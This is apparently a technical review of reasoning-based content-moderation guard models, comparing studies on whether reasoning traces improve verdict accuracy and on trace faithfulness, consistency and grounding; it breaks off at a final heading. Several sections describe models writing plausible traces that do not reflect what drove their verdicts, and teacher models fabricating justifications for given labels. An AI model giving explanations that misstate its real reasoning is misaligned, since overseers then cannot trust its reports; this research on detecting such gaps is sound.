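# Reasoning before the verdict in content-moderation models trained by reinforcement learning

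## Background: moderation models that reason before they decide

Content moderation means checking posts, images, messages and chatbot replies against written rules and acting on whatever breaks them. Online platforms and AI companies now use language models, called guard models, for much of this checking. The written rules are the model's policy, and the label it returns, safe or unsafe, is its verdict. Some guard models return the verdict immediately, while others first write out their reasoning about the content, called a trace. Developers train many of these reasoning guards with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing traces takes time and computing power, and researchers disagree about whether it makes verdicts more accurate and whether the reasons in a trace are the ones that determined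 the verdict.

### The task

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, treats moderation as a classification problem. The moderation model estimates the probability that a piece of content violates a given policy. The operator picks a threshold between 0 and 1, and the verdict is "unsafe" if the probability is at or above the threshold.

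The content can be anything the guard can read. A guard that protects a chatbot usually has two jobs, which *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sets out separately: it checks the user's prompt before the chatbot receives it, and it checks the prompt and the chatbot's reply together before the user sees the reply. The policy is not always part of the input. A traditional classifier is not given the policy, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. It learns the rules indirectly from thousands of labelled examples and has to be retrained when a rule changes. A guard that reads the policy along with the content can apply a new rule the same day, such as a gaming forum's rule about posts that discuss cheating. A guard can read a policy without producing a reasoning trace. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one that takes a list of forbidden categories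 as input and answers with only a label.

Suppose a gardening forum has this rule: "Posts may not offer goods for sale. Members may give things away or name products they have used." A member writes: "Forty spare tomato seedlings here, two euros a pot. Message me." The complete output of a direct-label guard would be:

```
unsafe
```

A reasoning guard would produce something like this:

```
<reasoning>
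The post offers seedlings at two euros a pot. The rule allows gifts
and product names but not offers of sale. A price makes this a sale.
</reasoning>
{"verdict": "unsafe"}
```

"Unsafe" here means only that the post breaks the policy. The tags let a program separate the trace from the verdict, and the answer field lets it read the verdict without interpreting prose. Inan and colleagues take the score from the probability of the first word of output. But a reasoning guard writes a trace before the word "unsafe", so its probability for that word depends on which trace it wrote.

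### How developers train a guard

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, describes the relevant methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce finished outputs. For the seedlings post, a person or, often in practice, a larger model would write the trace and verdict above, and the guard would learn to produce that text.

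Preference training uses pairs of outputs in which one is better than the other. For example, the guard might generate two traces about the seedlings, one ending in "unsafe" and the other in "safe". Training raises the probability of the correct output relative to the incorrect one. Lambert associates preference training mainly with style and hard-to-quantify human tastes, but a developer can also build the pairs from right and wrong verdicts.

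In reinforcement learning, the guard learns from its own outputs instead of from model answers. It writes several outputs for the same post, a reward function scores each, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When a simple program can do the scoring, Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a guard, the program typically checks whether the verdict matches the reference label (the label reward) and whether the tags and answer field are in place (the format reward). Neither check covers the reasoning between the tags, so a correctly formatted output whose only reasoning was "Tomatoes are red" would get the full reward if its verdict, "unsafe", matched the label. "Verifiable" also means less here than in mathematics, because the program verifies agreement with a human label. Liu and colleagues at Meta point out that moderation has nothing like a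 compiler to check the intermediate steps.

Developers often combine the methods. A cold start is a round of supervised fine-tuning on example traces before reinforcement learning begins.

Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is the direct-label model that later papers most often use as a baseline. It is a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on its makers' own labelled prompts and replies. Reasoning guards followed in early 2025. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, with example traces from GPT-4o, while *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a guard on critiques from larger models. Guards trained with reinforcement learning appeared within months. In May, *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to images, using a cold start before reinforcement learning.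 In June, RSafe did without the cold start. In October, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight version of an approach it had developed for an internal tool. OpenAI had begun training that tool by rewarding agreement with expert judgments. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) both argue that a guard without a trace can often do the same job with a small fraction of the computation. *AdaGuard* (2026), from October, uses reinforcement learning to teach a guard when to reason, which cuts its output by about a third compared with reasoning every time.

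### How to score a guard

Most of these disputes depend on a few measures. Suppose a guard model labels 1,000 posts, and human reviewers have marked 100 of them unsafe.

| Reference label | Guard: unsafe | Guard: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are unsafe, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of unsafe posts that the guard flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe posts that it flags by mistake, 40 of 900, or 4.4%. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

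F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

The harmonic mean stays near the lower of precision and recall, so a guard that flags almost nothing gets a low score for its poor recall, even if its precision is perfect. Plain accuracy is less useful because a guard that called every post safe would reach 90% in this example, compared with 94% for the guard being measured.

Guard papers report F1 as standard, with "harmful" as the positive class. GuardReasoner (Liu et al.) averages F1 across benchmarks weighted by sample count, so ToxicChat, with 2,853 samples, counts far more than SimpleSafetyTests, with 100.

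An F1 score also depends on how common unsafe content is in the test set. If the same guard, with the same recall and false-positive rate, screens 10,000 posts of which only 100 are unsafe, it still catches 80 of them but now also flags about 440 safe posts. Precision drops to 15% and F1 to 0.26. Research datasets tend to contain a much higher share of violations. In the dataset behind Llama Guard, about 48% of the prompts fall into a forbidden category.

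Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids the problem. The evaluator decides what share of safe posts the guard may flag, for instance 1%, which is 9 of the 900 in the table. The evaluator then raises the threshold until only 9 safe posts score above it and counts the unsafe posts that also do. If 55 of the 100 unsafe posts score above it, recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 55%. This is close to what an operator with millions of harmless posts a day needs to know, and it can separate guards that look alike on other measures. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* reports that a small label-only model matched the accuracy of a reasoning guard three times its size and had far higher recall at a strict false-positive rate.

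The Meta study uses a related measure, recall at 90% precision. It requires 90% of flags to be correct, so the result does depend on how much of the data is unsafe.

### What a trace can do

A trace may help the model compute the verdict. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each depends on all the text before it. Once the guard has written that the seedlings have a price, it can use that observation when it chooses between "safe" and "unsafe". Zheng and colleagues define a reasoning guard as one function that produces the trace and another that computes the verdict from the trace alone. This is an idealisation, because the policy and the post are still in the model's input when it writes the verdict, so it can rely on them and ignore the trace. Whether it does so is an empirical question. *AdaGuard* reports some evidence that traces contribute to the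 verdict. At almost every step of training, reasoning corrected more wrong verdicts than it changed from right to wrong.

A trace may also help by serving as a training target. THINKGUARD is the clearest example because it writes the label before the critique, so the critique cannot affect the verdict, and a user can stop the output after the label. Wen and colleagues still measured an average F1 of 74.8 over four benchmarks, against 72.3 for the same base model fine-tuned on labels alone. The gain came from ToxicChat (63.5 against 56.0) and WildGuardMix (78.7 against 73.8), while the label-only model was slightly ahead on the other two. This suggests that training a guard to explain its verdicts can improve them even when the explanation comes after the verdict.

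Finally, people can use the reasoning as a record. A forum member who appeals can learn which rule the guard cited, and a developer can look for misreadings of the policy. Zheng and colleagues go further, saying that an operator can trace each blocking decision back to violations identified in the reasoning. OpenAI likewise offers the reasoning trace as a way to understand how the model reaches its decisions.

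A guard can write out its reasoning without that reasoning determining its verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* found that the reasoning guard in its experiments mostly justified a first-glance verdict and overturned it on only about 5% of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* found that resampling a guard's trace five times changed just 2.5% of its verdicts on text. The resampling result rules out the idea that the guard's verdict depends on the particular argument it happens to write, but it doesn't show on its own that the traces had no effect, since a guard that reasoned soundly every time would also reach the same verdict every time.

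### Three properties that the word "faithful" runs together

People who ask whether they can trust a trace may mean any of several properties, and a trace can lack any one of them and still have the others.

A trace is causally faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the verdict. Suppose the gardening guard has learned to flag any post containing "Message me". It flags the seedlings post for that phrase, but the reason given in its trace is the price. The verdict is right and the trace reads well, yet the guard would also flag a member who wrote "Message me" in a post giving seedlings away. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because a person who understood the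 model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes and a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

Trace–verdict consistency is a weaker requirement. The verdict only has to follow from the trace, whatever actually caused the verdict. A model fails this requirement if it concludes in its trace that "a price makes this a sale" and then returns "safe". *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-enforcement, which lets harmful content through. The paper calls the opposite case over-enforcement, where the model finds nothing wrong in its trace but returns "unsafe", blocking people who did nothing wrong.

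A trace has policy grounding if it applies the right rule correctly to the content. Suppose the trace had said that the forum bans all mention of money. The verdict on the seedlings would still be correct and follow from the trace, and the misreading might even have caused it. But the guard would also flag a member who mentions what a bag of compost cost. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that these models can fail in this way, producing traces with language that does not reflect the policy they were asked to interpret.

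Consistency and grounding are much easier to check than causal faithfulness. Wang and colleagues score grounding with a judge that is given the policy, the content and the trace, and consistency with a judge that is given the trace and the verdict. Neither judge has access to what happened inside the guard, so a guard could score perfectly on both and still reach its verdicts by a process that its traces don't describe. The ConsisGuard paper itself raises this possibility.

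Papers use "faithfulness" to mean different things. In the Meta study, it means how well the model follows its instructions, while "factuality" means whether the trace sticks to the facts in the policy, which is close to grounding. The ConsisGuard paper uses "faithful enforcement" to mean consistency. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, note that work on hallucination uses "faithfulness" for how closely an output matches the user's input, and they describe one evaluation that counts a case as faithful only if the reasoning and the answer are both correct. By that last standard, the guard that misread the rule about money would be unfaithful even if its misreading produced the verdict. So when the Meta study reports that additional rewards improved "faithfulness", builders can conclude that the traces followed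 instructions better, but they would need a different experiment to find out whether the traces determined the verdicts.

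## Deciding whether to ask for reasoning: the effect on accuracy

Developers usually add traces because they expect more accurate verdicts, and GuardReasoner's results look like good support for this. Its largest version, with 8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 84.09 on 13 benchmarks of harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals. Llama Guard 3, a label-only guard of the same size from Meta, averaged 63.25, and GPT-4o averaged 78.62 when prompted to think step by step. GuardReasoner therefore leads Llama Guard 3 by 20.84 points and GPT-4o by 5.47. (Liu and colleagues give the lead over GPT-4o as 5.74, which does not match their own averages.)

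### What the headline gains mix together

A gap between two finished guards can come from the reasoning trace, but it can also come from the base model, its size, the training data or the training objective. GuardReasoner 8B and Llama Guard 3 share a base, Llama 3.1 8B, so base and size cannot explain the gap between them. Training data can help explain it, because GuardReasoner learned from the training portions of four datasets that also supply six of the 13 benchmarks. The choice of tasks also affects the gap. Llama Guard 3 labels content safe or unsafe and has no label for refusals, yet refusal detection makes up a third of the average. GuardReasoner leads by 12.6 points on prompts, 16.3 on replies and 33.6 on refusals, so more than half of its total lead comes from a task that Meta did not build Llama Guard 3 to do.

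WildGuard is a more informative comparison because it is a label-only guard with 7 billion parameters and its training set supplied about two-thirds of GuardReasoner's examples. It averaged 81.96, 2.1 points below GuardReasoner 8B and slightly above the 1B version.

The comparison with GPT-4o has different problems. GPT-4o had not been trained for this task, and it declined to answer about 37% of the requests. Liu and colleagues counted these refusals as "harmful" or "refusal" verdicts. Their results also include a cleaner comparison, between the same general model with and without a step-by-step prompt. The prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 73.72 to 78.62, but GPT-4's only from 79.57 to 79.85.

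They also ran a same-base comparison, training one base model on the same data with and without traces so that only the trace differs. Supervised training on traces gave an average F1 of 81.01 at 1B, against 74.71 for labels alone, and 83.34 at 8B, against 67.48. These gains are large, but the label-only models look badly trained, since their average F1 falls as model size increases. At 8B, a label-only model trained on WildGuard's data alone scored 87.65 on refusals, and adding the other three datasets lowered this to 56.57. The lack of a trace cannot explain that drop, because neither model produced one.

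### Same-base comparisons with stronger baselines

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) of NVIDIA, in *Safety Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard. One copy learned to output only the labels and the other to write a reasoning trace first. The team gave the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 the correct labels, had it write the example traces, and removed rambling traces and traces that mentioned the labels. Averaged across standard safety benchmarks, F1 was 83.2 for the label-only copy and 84.1 for the copy that wrote traces. Traces raised F1 from 72.4 to 79.3 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark and from 87.9 to 93.8 on the replies in XSTest, which tests for false alarms on harmless content, but lowered it from 81.2 to 77.0 on the replies in Aegis 2.0.

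Each of these scores averages four generations from one trained model, so it does not show how much the result would change if the team trained the model again. Another experiment in the paper gives some idea of that variation. When the team trained reasoning guards on four different random sets of 5,000 examples, overall F1 had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so a gain of 0.9 looks small. But when the team repeated the comparison on a second base model, Gemma-3-4B, F1 rose more, from 80.7 to 83.0, and two gains in the same direction are less likely to be due to chance.

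Sreedhar and colleagues also tested whether the benefit comes from writing traces or only from training on them. They trained another copy of Llama on a mixture in which half the examples had traces and half had only labels, with a marker in the input to select the mode. This guard averaged 84.7 in label-only mode, 1.5 points above the guard trained without traces, and 84.6 in reasoning mode. So on these benchmarks Llama gained from training on traces but writing them added nothing further, much as THINKGUARD gained from training on critiques that came after the verdict. Writing the trace did help Gemma, however, whose mixed version averaged 81.6 in label-only mode and 83.0 in reasoning mode.

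The paper's abstract claims that reasoning guards need far fewer training examples than label-only guards. As evidence, the paper reports F1 scores of 74.6 with 500 examples, 78.0 with 1,000, 82.8 with 2,500 and 84.0 with 5,000, which is practically the score from the full dataset. However, all of these guards wrote traces. A developer can conclude from the scores that 5,000 good traces may be enough, but not that 5,000 labels would be too few.

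In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Dongbin Na ran a stricter comparison using GuardReasoner's training set of 127,465 examples. Na trained Llama-3.2-1B to produce either the trace and the verdict or the verdict alone, using the same data, optimiser and schedule, with three random seeds for each. The model averaged 81.35 with traces and 81.42 without. The score without traces is 6.7 points higher than Liu and colleagues' label-only score for the same base model, and about level with their score for supervised training on traces. A weak baseline can therefore account for all of GuardReasoner's apparent gain at this size.

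| Study | Base model | Labels only | With traces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 74.71 | 81.01 | +6.30 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 72.74 | 81.94 | +9.20 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 67.48 | 83.34 | +15.86 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2 | 84.1 | +0.9 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 80.7 | 83.0 | +2.3 |
| *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* | Llama-3.2-1B | 81.42 | 81.35 | −0.07 |
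| *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* | T5-base | 80.02 | 72.97 | −7.05 |

Na reports scores to two decimal places, but the standard deviation across runs was as high as 0.4. With three runs per arm, the null result is still compatible with a true gain of about 0.8 points from traces, close to what Sreedhar and colleagues found on Llama. Training was also limited to one pass through the data with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This may have held back the reasoning arm, because a trace is much more to learn than a label. Na partly addresses this concern by scoring the released GuardReasoner-1B, which was fully fine-tuned for three passes and then given preference training. It reached 82.05, only 0.63 points above the label-only run.

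The large drop on T5-base, an older and smaller model, is probably weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Na suspects exposure bias, meaning that the model continues a perfect example trace in training but has to continue its own in use, where its errors accumulate. Na treats the T5 result as supporting evidence only. In the conclusion, Na extends the null result to 3 billion parameters, but trained no label-only model of that size. The evidence at 3B is that the released GuardReasoner-3B scored 82.50, slightly below a much smaller guard with a different architecture.

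That smaller guard is LeanGuard, which Na built on ModernBERT, an encoder with 395 million parameters. An encoder reads the whole text at once and returns scores instead of writing words. LeanGuard averaged 82.90 without any reasoning trace. ModernBERT has newer pretraining than Llama and a different design, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning, and Na claims only that a small classifier is sufficient. With a quarter of the training set, LeanGuard reached 81.43, so label-only training can level off early too.

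Na also corrupted some of LeanGuard's training labels, because some developers assume that a heavier reasoning guard will cope better with bad labels. F1 fell from 83.04 on clean labels, in the run used for this test, to 82.16 with 10% of the labels wrong and 80.56 with 30% wrong. A label-only T5 lost almost twice as much for each additional 10%. LeanGuard therefore tolerates label noise well, but Na didn't train a reasoning guard on the corrupted labels for comparison. Na instead argues that if a reasoning trace mostly justifies a first-glance verdict, it will also justify the wrong verdicts the model learned from bad labels. The separate finding that LeanGuard keeps more recall at a strict false-positive rate is about thresholds and isn't evidence of noise tolerance.

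### Replies, prompts and images

GuardReasoner-VL, the version that accepts images, is closer to the guards in question because its developers trained it with reinforcement learning. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, also by Na, compares the 3B model with ResponseGuard, a label-only guard with 2 billion parameters that Na trained on the same 123,093 examples without the reasoning traces.

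| Average F1 | ResponseGuard-2B (label only) | GuardReasoner-VL-3B (traces) |
|---|---|---|
| Replies, text | 79.71 | 78.83 |
| Replies, with images | 71.60 | 71.19 |
| **Replies, all** | **77.31** | **76.56** |
| Prompts, text | 77.76 | 78.74 |
| Prompts, harmful images | 65.52 | 70.93 |
| Prompts, image and text pairs | 82.41 | 86.47 |
| **Prompts, all** | **75.91** | **78.71** |

The label-only guard scores slightly higher on replies and clearly lower on prompts, mostly because of the images. But the two guards also have different backbones and sizes. ResponseGuard was trained to output a single probability, while GuardReasoner-VL was trained to generate text and then went through reinforcement learning. Any of these differences could produce a gap of one to three points in either direction.

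Na hypothesizes that the image gap comes from perception. Both guards read images through a vision encoder that training left unchanged, and Na suspects that these encoders supply poor evidence, but did not retrain them to test the idea. As support, Na reports that GuardReasoner-VL directs only about 6% of its attention to the image when it produces the verdict, whereas an even spread would give 47%. Neither point convincingly explains the gap. A weakness common to both guards cannot by itself explain why one does better. Low attention to the image during the verdict is also what one would expect if the guard had already described the image in its trace and was now reading that description, in which case the trace would be useful.

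### Why traces might make no difference

Na attributes the null result on text to the decision being almost linearly separable. A guard converts each text into a long list of numbers, and the decision is linearly separable if some weighted sum of those numbers is above a cut-off for every harmful text and below it for every harmless one. When Na projected the encoder's numbers onto a single line, the result had an AUC of 0.926, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful text scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 92.6% of the time. Such a problem has few intermediate steps for a reasoning trace to work through. Na connects this with a finding by Sprague and colleagues that step-by-step reasoning brings large gains almost only in mathematics and symbolic tasks.

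There is also an argument from information theory. Let X be the input, Y the correct label and R the trace. The guard writes R from X, so

I(Y; R | X) = 0

The trace provides no further information about the label to someone who already has the input. Na concedes that this does not settle the question, because a trace could still make the label easier to compute. Writing out long division likewise makes the quotient easier to compute, though it adds no information to the two numbers.

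The AUC is weaker evidence about the task than it looks. Training an encoder to classify through a linear layer pushes its representation towards linear separability, so a high AUC mostly reflects the encoder's accuracy. The same AUC from a model not trained for moderation would be stronger evidence about the task.

Na also allows for the rival explanation that the benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to improve scores. Consistent with this, nearly every recent guard scores between 97 and 100 on SimpleSafetyTests, and LeanGuard matches GuardReasoner-1B even when LeanGuard reads only the first 512 tokens of each input. But guards score well below the maximum on other benchmarks, mostly in the 70s on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set.

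Errors in the reference labels may explain part of the remaining gap. Liu and colleagues had three people relabel cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the labels, showing them the model's verdict and explanation. On the corrected labels, the 8B model's average F1 on prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92. The procedure favours GuardReasoner, since the reviewers saw its arguments and checked only the cases it had apparently got wrong. Still, if even a quarter of that rise reflects real labelling errors, their effect is about 2.2 points, which is larger than most of the differences between guards with and without traces. A real benefit from reasoning could then be hard to detect, because a benchmark's clear cases can be too easy to show it and the labels on its hard cases too noisy.

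If moderation itself is a simple decision, reasoning traces should not improve accuracy on harder tests either. But if the current benchmarks are too easy, traces should improve accuracy on tests that require the guard to reason.

### Where a trace should help

The effect of reasoning on accuracy has been best tested on policies absent from the guard's training data. Sreedhar and colleagues used two sets of such policies, DynaGuardrail and CoSA. DynaGuardrail includes rules against giving financial or tax advice. CoSA has rules that contradict ordinary safety training, such as a game studio's policy that permits slurs. On Llama, reasoning traces raised average F1 over both sets from 84.5 to 87.8. Nearly all of the gain came from CoSA (81.8 to 88.2), where the rules differ most from those in the training data. In the game setting alone, the score rose from 72.0 to 86.5.

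Guards that learned to write one-sentence traces did as well as guards with full traces on standard benchmarks, but on the new policies they averaged 85.4, compared with 87.8 for guards with full traces. This is some evidence that the guard uses the extra reasoning when the rule is unfamiliar.

The Gemma results do not support the same conclusion. The paper's summary says that its reasoning guards did better particularly on new policies, but Gemma's average rose only from 83.1 to 83.4. A gain on CoSA from 81.8 to 83.7 was offset by a loss on DynaGuardrail, where F1 for the rule against tax advice fell from 87.4 to 74.5. CoSA scores are also unstable, varying by about 2 points between repeated generations for the Llama reasoning guard.

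*YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report on a guard model from Alibaba, also tested general Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning and were not trained for moderation. When the models applied a shop's rules on prohibited goods, reasoning raised F1 from 49 to 92 for the 8B model and from 81 to 95 for the 32B model. When the rules widened or narrowed an existing category, reasoning raised F1 from 7 to 71 for the 8B model and from 66 to 77 for the 32B model. The 8B model scored only 7 without reasoning because it caught just 4% of the violations, so the comparison partly measures how badly a model without moderation training does when it has to answer at once.

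YuFeng-XGuard gives its label before any explanation. Its developers trained it on synthetic examples in which the rules changed from one input to the next, sometimes reversing the correct verdict. It scored 91 on the shop's rules and 75 on the changed categories, close to the reasoning versions of Qwen3. So a guard may be able to learn to apply new rules without a reasoning trace if its training includes enough changing rules. Sreedhar and colleagues trained their label-only guard on a fixed policy, which may explain its poor results on CoSA as much as the missing trace does.

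The benchmark results in *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) are less favourable to reasoning. One task applies four sets of rules, such as those for an esports chat that permits general insults, to the same kind of content. Turning reasoning on raised DeepSeek-v3.1's average F1 from 60 to 65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 57 to 55.

The benefit of reasoning on new policies therefore depends on the model, and it is smallest for guards trained to handle changing rules. Reasoning could improve accuracy for a guard that must follow policies its developers have not seen, but they would need to measure the benefit on policies like those they expect.

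In theory, a trace should help most with multi-step policies. Suppose the gardening forum allowed sales by anyone who had been a member for more than a year, but also required the buyer to have a permit for any plant on an invasive-species list. The guard would have to establish several facts and combine them in the right order, which a single weighted sum handles badly. Na expects traces to help with such compositional rules and with decisions that require looking something up. None of the same-base comparisons above tests these policies separately.

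In the GMP benchmark's other task, the model has to list every violation in a post that may break several rules. With reasoning, F1 over all labels fell from 83 to 68 for DeepSeek-v3.1 and from 83 to 78 for GLM-4.5. DeepSeek-v3.1's scores are hard to interpret because it was one of the three models that supplied the benchmark's draft labels, but GLM-4.5 had no part in the labelling and its score also fell. Dong and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning draws a model away from the literal instructions. Finding several independent violations is more like running through a checklist than following a chain of conditions, so the result does not show that reasoning traces would fail on the forum's rule about sales.

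There is only indirect evidence that reasoning helps when a prompt's intent is ambiguous. A question about how much of a medicine is dangerous could come from a worried parent or from someone planning harm, and a reasoning trace lets the guard compare the two readings. In the ResponseGuard experiment, the reasoning guard's one-point lead on text prompts is consistent with this benefit, and Na recommends keeping reasoning for such prompts. The gain on XSTest that Sreedhar and colleagues found with Llama is also consistent with it, although the gain with Gemma was under one point. Neither study compared the effect of traces on clear and ambiguous test items. That comparison would require labeling an existing test set for ambiguity, but no new training.

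### The missing comparison under reinforcement learning

All the same-base comparisons in the table use supervised fine-tuning, so they are limited evidence about guards trained with reinforcement learning. The example traces in supervised training usually come from a model that had already seen the correct label, so they may justify the verdict well without showing a good way to reach it. Reinforcement learning instead favours traces that lead the guard itself to the correct label. Traces could therefore improve accuracy after reinforcement learning even if they don't after supervised fine-tuning.

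A direct test would train two versions of a guard from the same base model and dataset, rewarding both for correct labels. One version would write a reasoning trace before its verdict, and the other would return only the verdict. The closest published experiment in moderation is an ablation in *YuFeng-XGuard*. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2 million examples, then trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each output against others the model produced for the same input. The reward depended on the safety label, the category of violation and the format. They tested the model before and after GRPO, each time with the label first and with the explanation first.

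| Average F1 over eight test sets | Label first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| After GRPO | 79.7 | 80.2 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 1.4 points lower on average when it explained before giving its label, but afterwards it scored 0.5 points higher. One would expect this if reinforcement learning teaches a guard to use its own reasoning, but the final advantage is small and comes mostly from the multilingual prompts test set, where explaining first scored 79.34 against 76.46. Over the other seven sets, the average advantage is less than 0.2 points. The supervised stage had also taught the model to give the label first, so the early loss may only reflect an unfamiliar order. Every output that GRPO rewarded contained an explanation, so the experiment has no version trained by reinforcement learning on labels alone. The developers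 released a guard without the GRPO stage because GRPO brought little improvement when the label came first.

Sreedhar and colleagues had less success with GRPO. They took a guard trained on 5,000 traces and continued training it on difficult examples, trying a range of settings. The best version gained about 1 point on one set of replies but lost 1 to 2 points on the other tasks, for an overall loss of 1.1 points. They observed that guards trained this way tended to miss more harmful content. Because the experiment compares two reasoning guards, it helps show whether reinforcement learning improves traces, but not whether a label-only guard would have done better than both.

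AdaGuard also used reinforcement learning and found that reasoning corrected more verdicts than it made wrong, but it compared two modes of one model, not two ways of training.

Developers can fill much of this gap for their own guard with little extra work. When the output is a single word, a reward for the correct label carries the same information as the label itself, so ordinary supervised training on labels is a reasonable substitute for the missing version. Anyone with enough labelled data to run reinforcement learning already has the data for this baseline. The baseline should use the same base model and examples as the reasoning guard, with training settings chosen just as carefully. The label-only scores of 74.71 and 81.42 on the same Llama model show how much a poorly tuned baseline can exaggerate the benefit of reasoning.

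## Preparing the first reasoning examples

The standard safety datasets contain labels but no reasoning traces, so developers usually have a second model, the teacher, write a trace for each labelled item. The guard, or student, then learns from these traces through supervised training. Most developers also show the teacher the correct label, which affects what the student learns.

### GuardReasoner's pipeline

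For each item in their four source datasets, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the user's prompt, the chatbot's reply and the correct labels, and asked it to write the reasoning that leads from the conversation to the labels. They told it to think step by step, make each step as small as possible, keep the reasoning consistent with the conclusion and follow a fixed format. This produced 127,544 examples containing 460,659 reasoning steps, about 3.6 per example. They then fine-tuned Llama models on the examples for three passes, with the reasoning placed before the labels.

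The second stage was preference training on the fine-tuned guard's own outputs. The guard answered each training item several times, with some randomness, and an item counted as hard if the guard got it right sometimes but not always. For each hard item, the team picked one correct and one incorrect output at random and trained the guard to prefer the correct one. Items with more wrong answers received more weight, within a range of 0.8 to 1.2. To find more hard items, the team trained three further guards on different subsets of the data and added the items on which those guards gave mixed answers. The 8B model trained on about 15,000 such pairs.

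Preference training raised GuardReasoner's average F1 by only 1.0 points at 1B and 0.7 at 8B. At 1B the gain came mostly from refusals, while F1 on prompts fell by 1.4 points. So most of GuardReasoner's performance was already there after supervised training on GPT-4o's traces. Preference training cannot use an item that every output gets wrong, because there is no correct output to prefer. For those items the student has only GPT-4o's trace to learn from.

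### What the correct label does to a trace

A teacher model that is given the correct label does not need to work out the verdict. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) object in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* that such a model produces reasoning to support a predetermined decision. The objection also applies to THINKGUARD, because GPT-4o and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 saw the correct labels when they wrote its critiques.

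An output from the DeepSeek teacher, printed in Wen and colleagues' appendix, shows the problem. A user asks how to ride the subway without paying, and a chatbot explains two ways to do it. The teacher's output treats the unsafe label as settled and gives reasons for it. It soon identifies fare evasion as theft. But the label also names a category that covers violence, so the output adds that "fare evasion can sometimes lead to confrontations", although nothing in the conversation involved one.

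The student will have no label when it is in use. Let X be the content, Y the label and R the trace. The teacher writes a trace that suits both X and Y, but the student has to write one from X alone, so it learns a mixture of the two kinds of trace:

P(R | X) = P(safe | X) × P(R | X, safe) + P(unsafe | X) × P(R | X, unsafe)

A student model can reproduce this mixture by guessing the label in its opening words and then justifying it. For the seedlings post on the gardening forum, a trace might open with "The post asks for money" or "The member has spare plants to share", and either opening largely determines the verdict. Few of the examples start towards one verdict and end at the other. This would help explain why the reasoning guard in Na's experiments, which used GuardReasoner's data, overturned its first-glance verdict on only about 5% of inputs.

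The most direct test of whether a teacher model will justify a wrong label comes from outside moderation. In *One Student, Many Teachers*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a small model multiple-choice questions, each with a wrong answer presented as correct. The model's reasoning ended at that answer on 59.1% of 44 science questions and 62.5% of 40 biology questions. A version of the model that saw no answer chose the same wrong options 15.9% and 12.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The samples are small, and GPT-4o might resist a wrong label more often than this model, which had only 1.7 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues argue that students inherit the habit of justifying a known answer, but they ran this test only on the teacher.

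*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Its teachers' explanations were close in meaning whether or not the teachers had seen the label. But the comparison covered only cases where the teacher also reached the correct label by itself, so little difference would be expected. The label matters more when the teacher would have decided otherwise. GPT-4o made many mistakes on GuardReasoner's benchmarks when it reasoned without labels, so such cases are probably common in the training data too. In some of them the label will be wrong, and the teacher will write a fluent justification for it anyway.

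Ma and colleagues criticize the shortcut of having a large model write reasoning with the verified answer in view, but they used it for two datasets that had no proper reasoning. Training on the bare answers instead had reduced the student model's reasoning to a restatement of the answer.

### Filters and teachers that do not see the label

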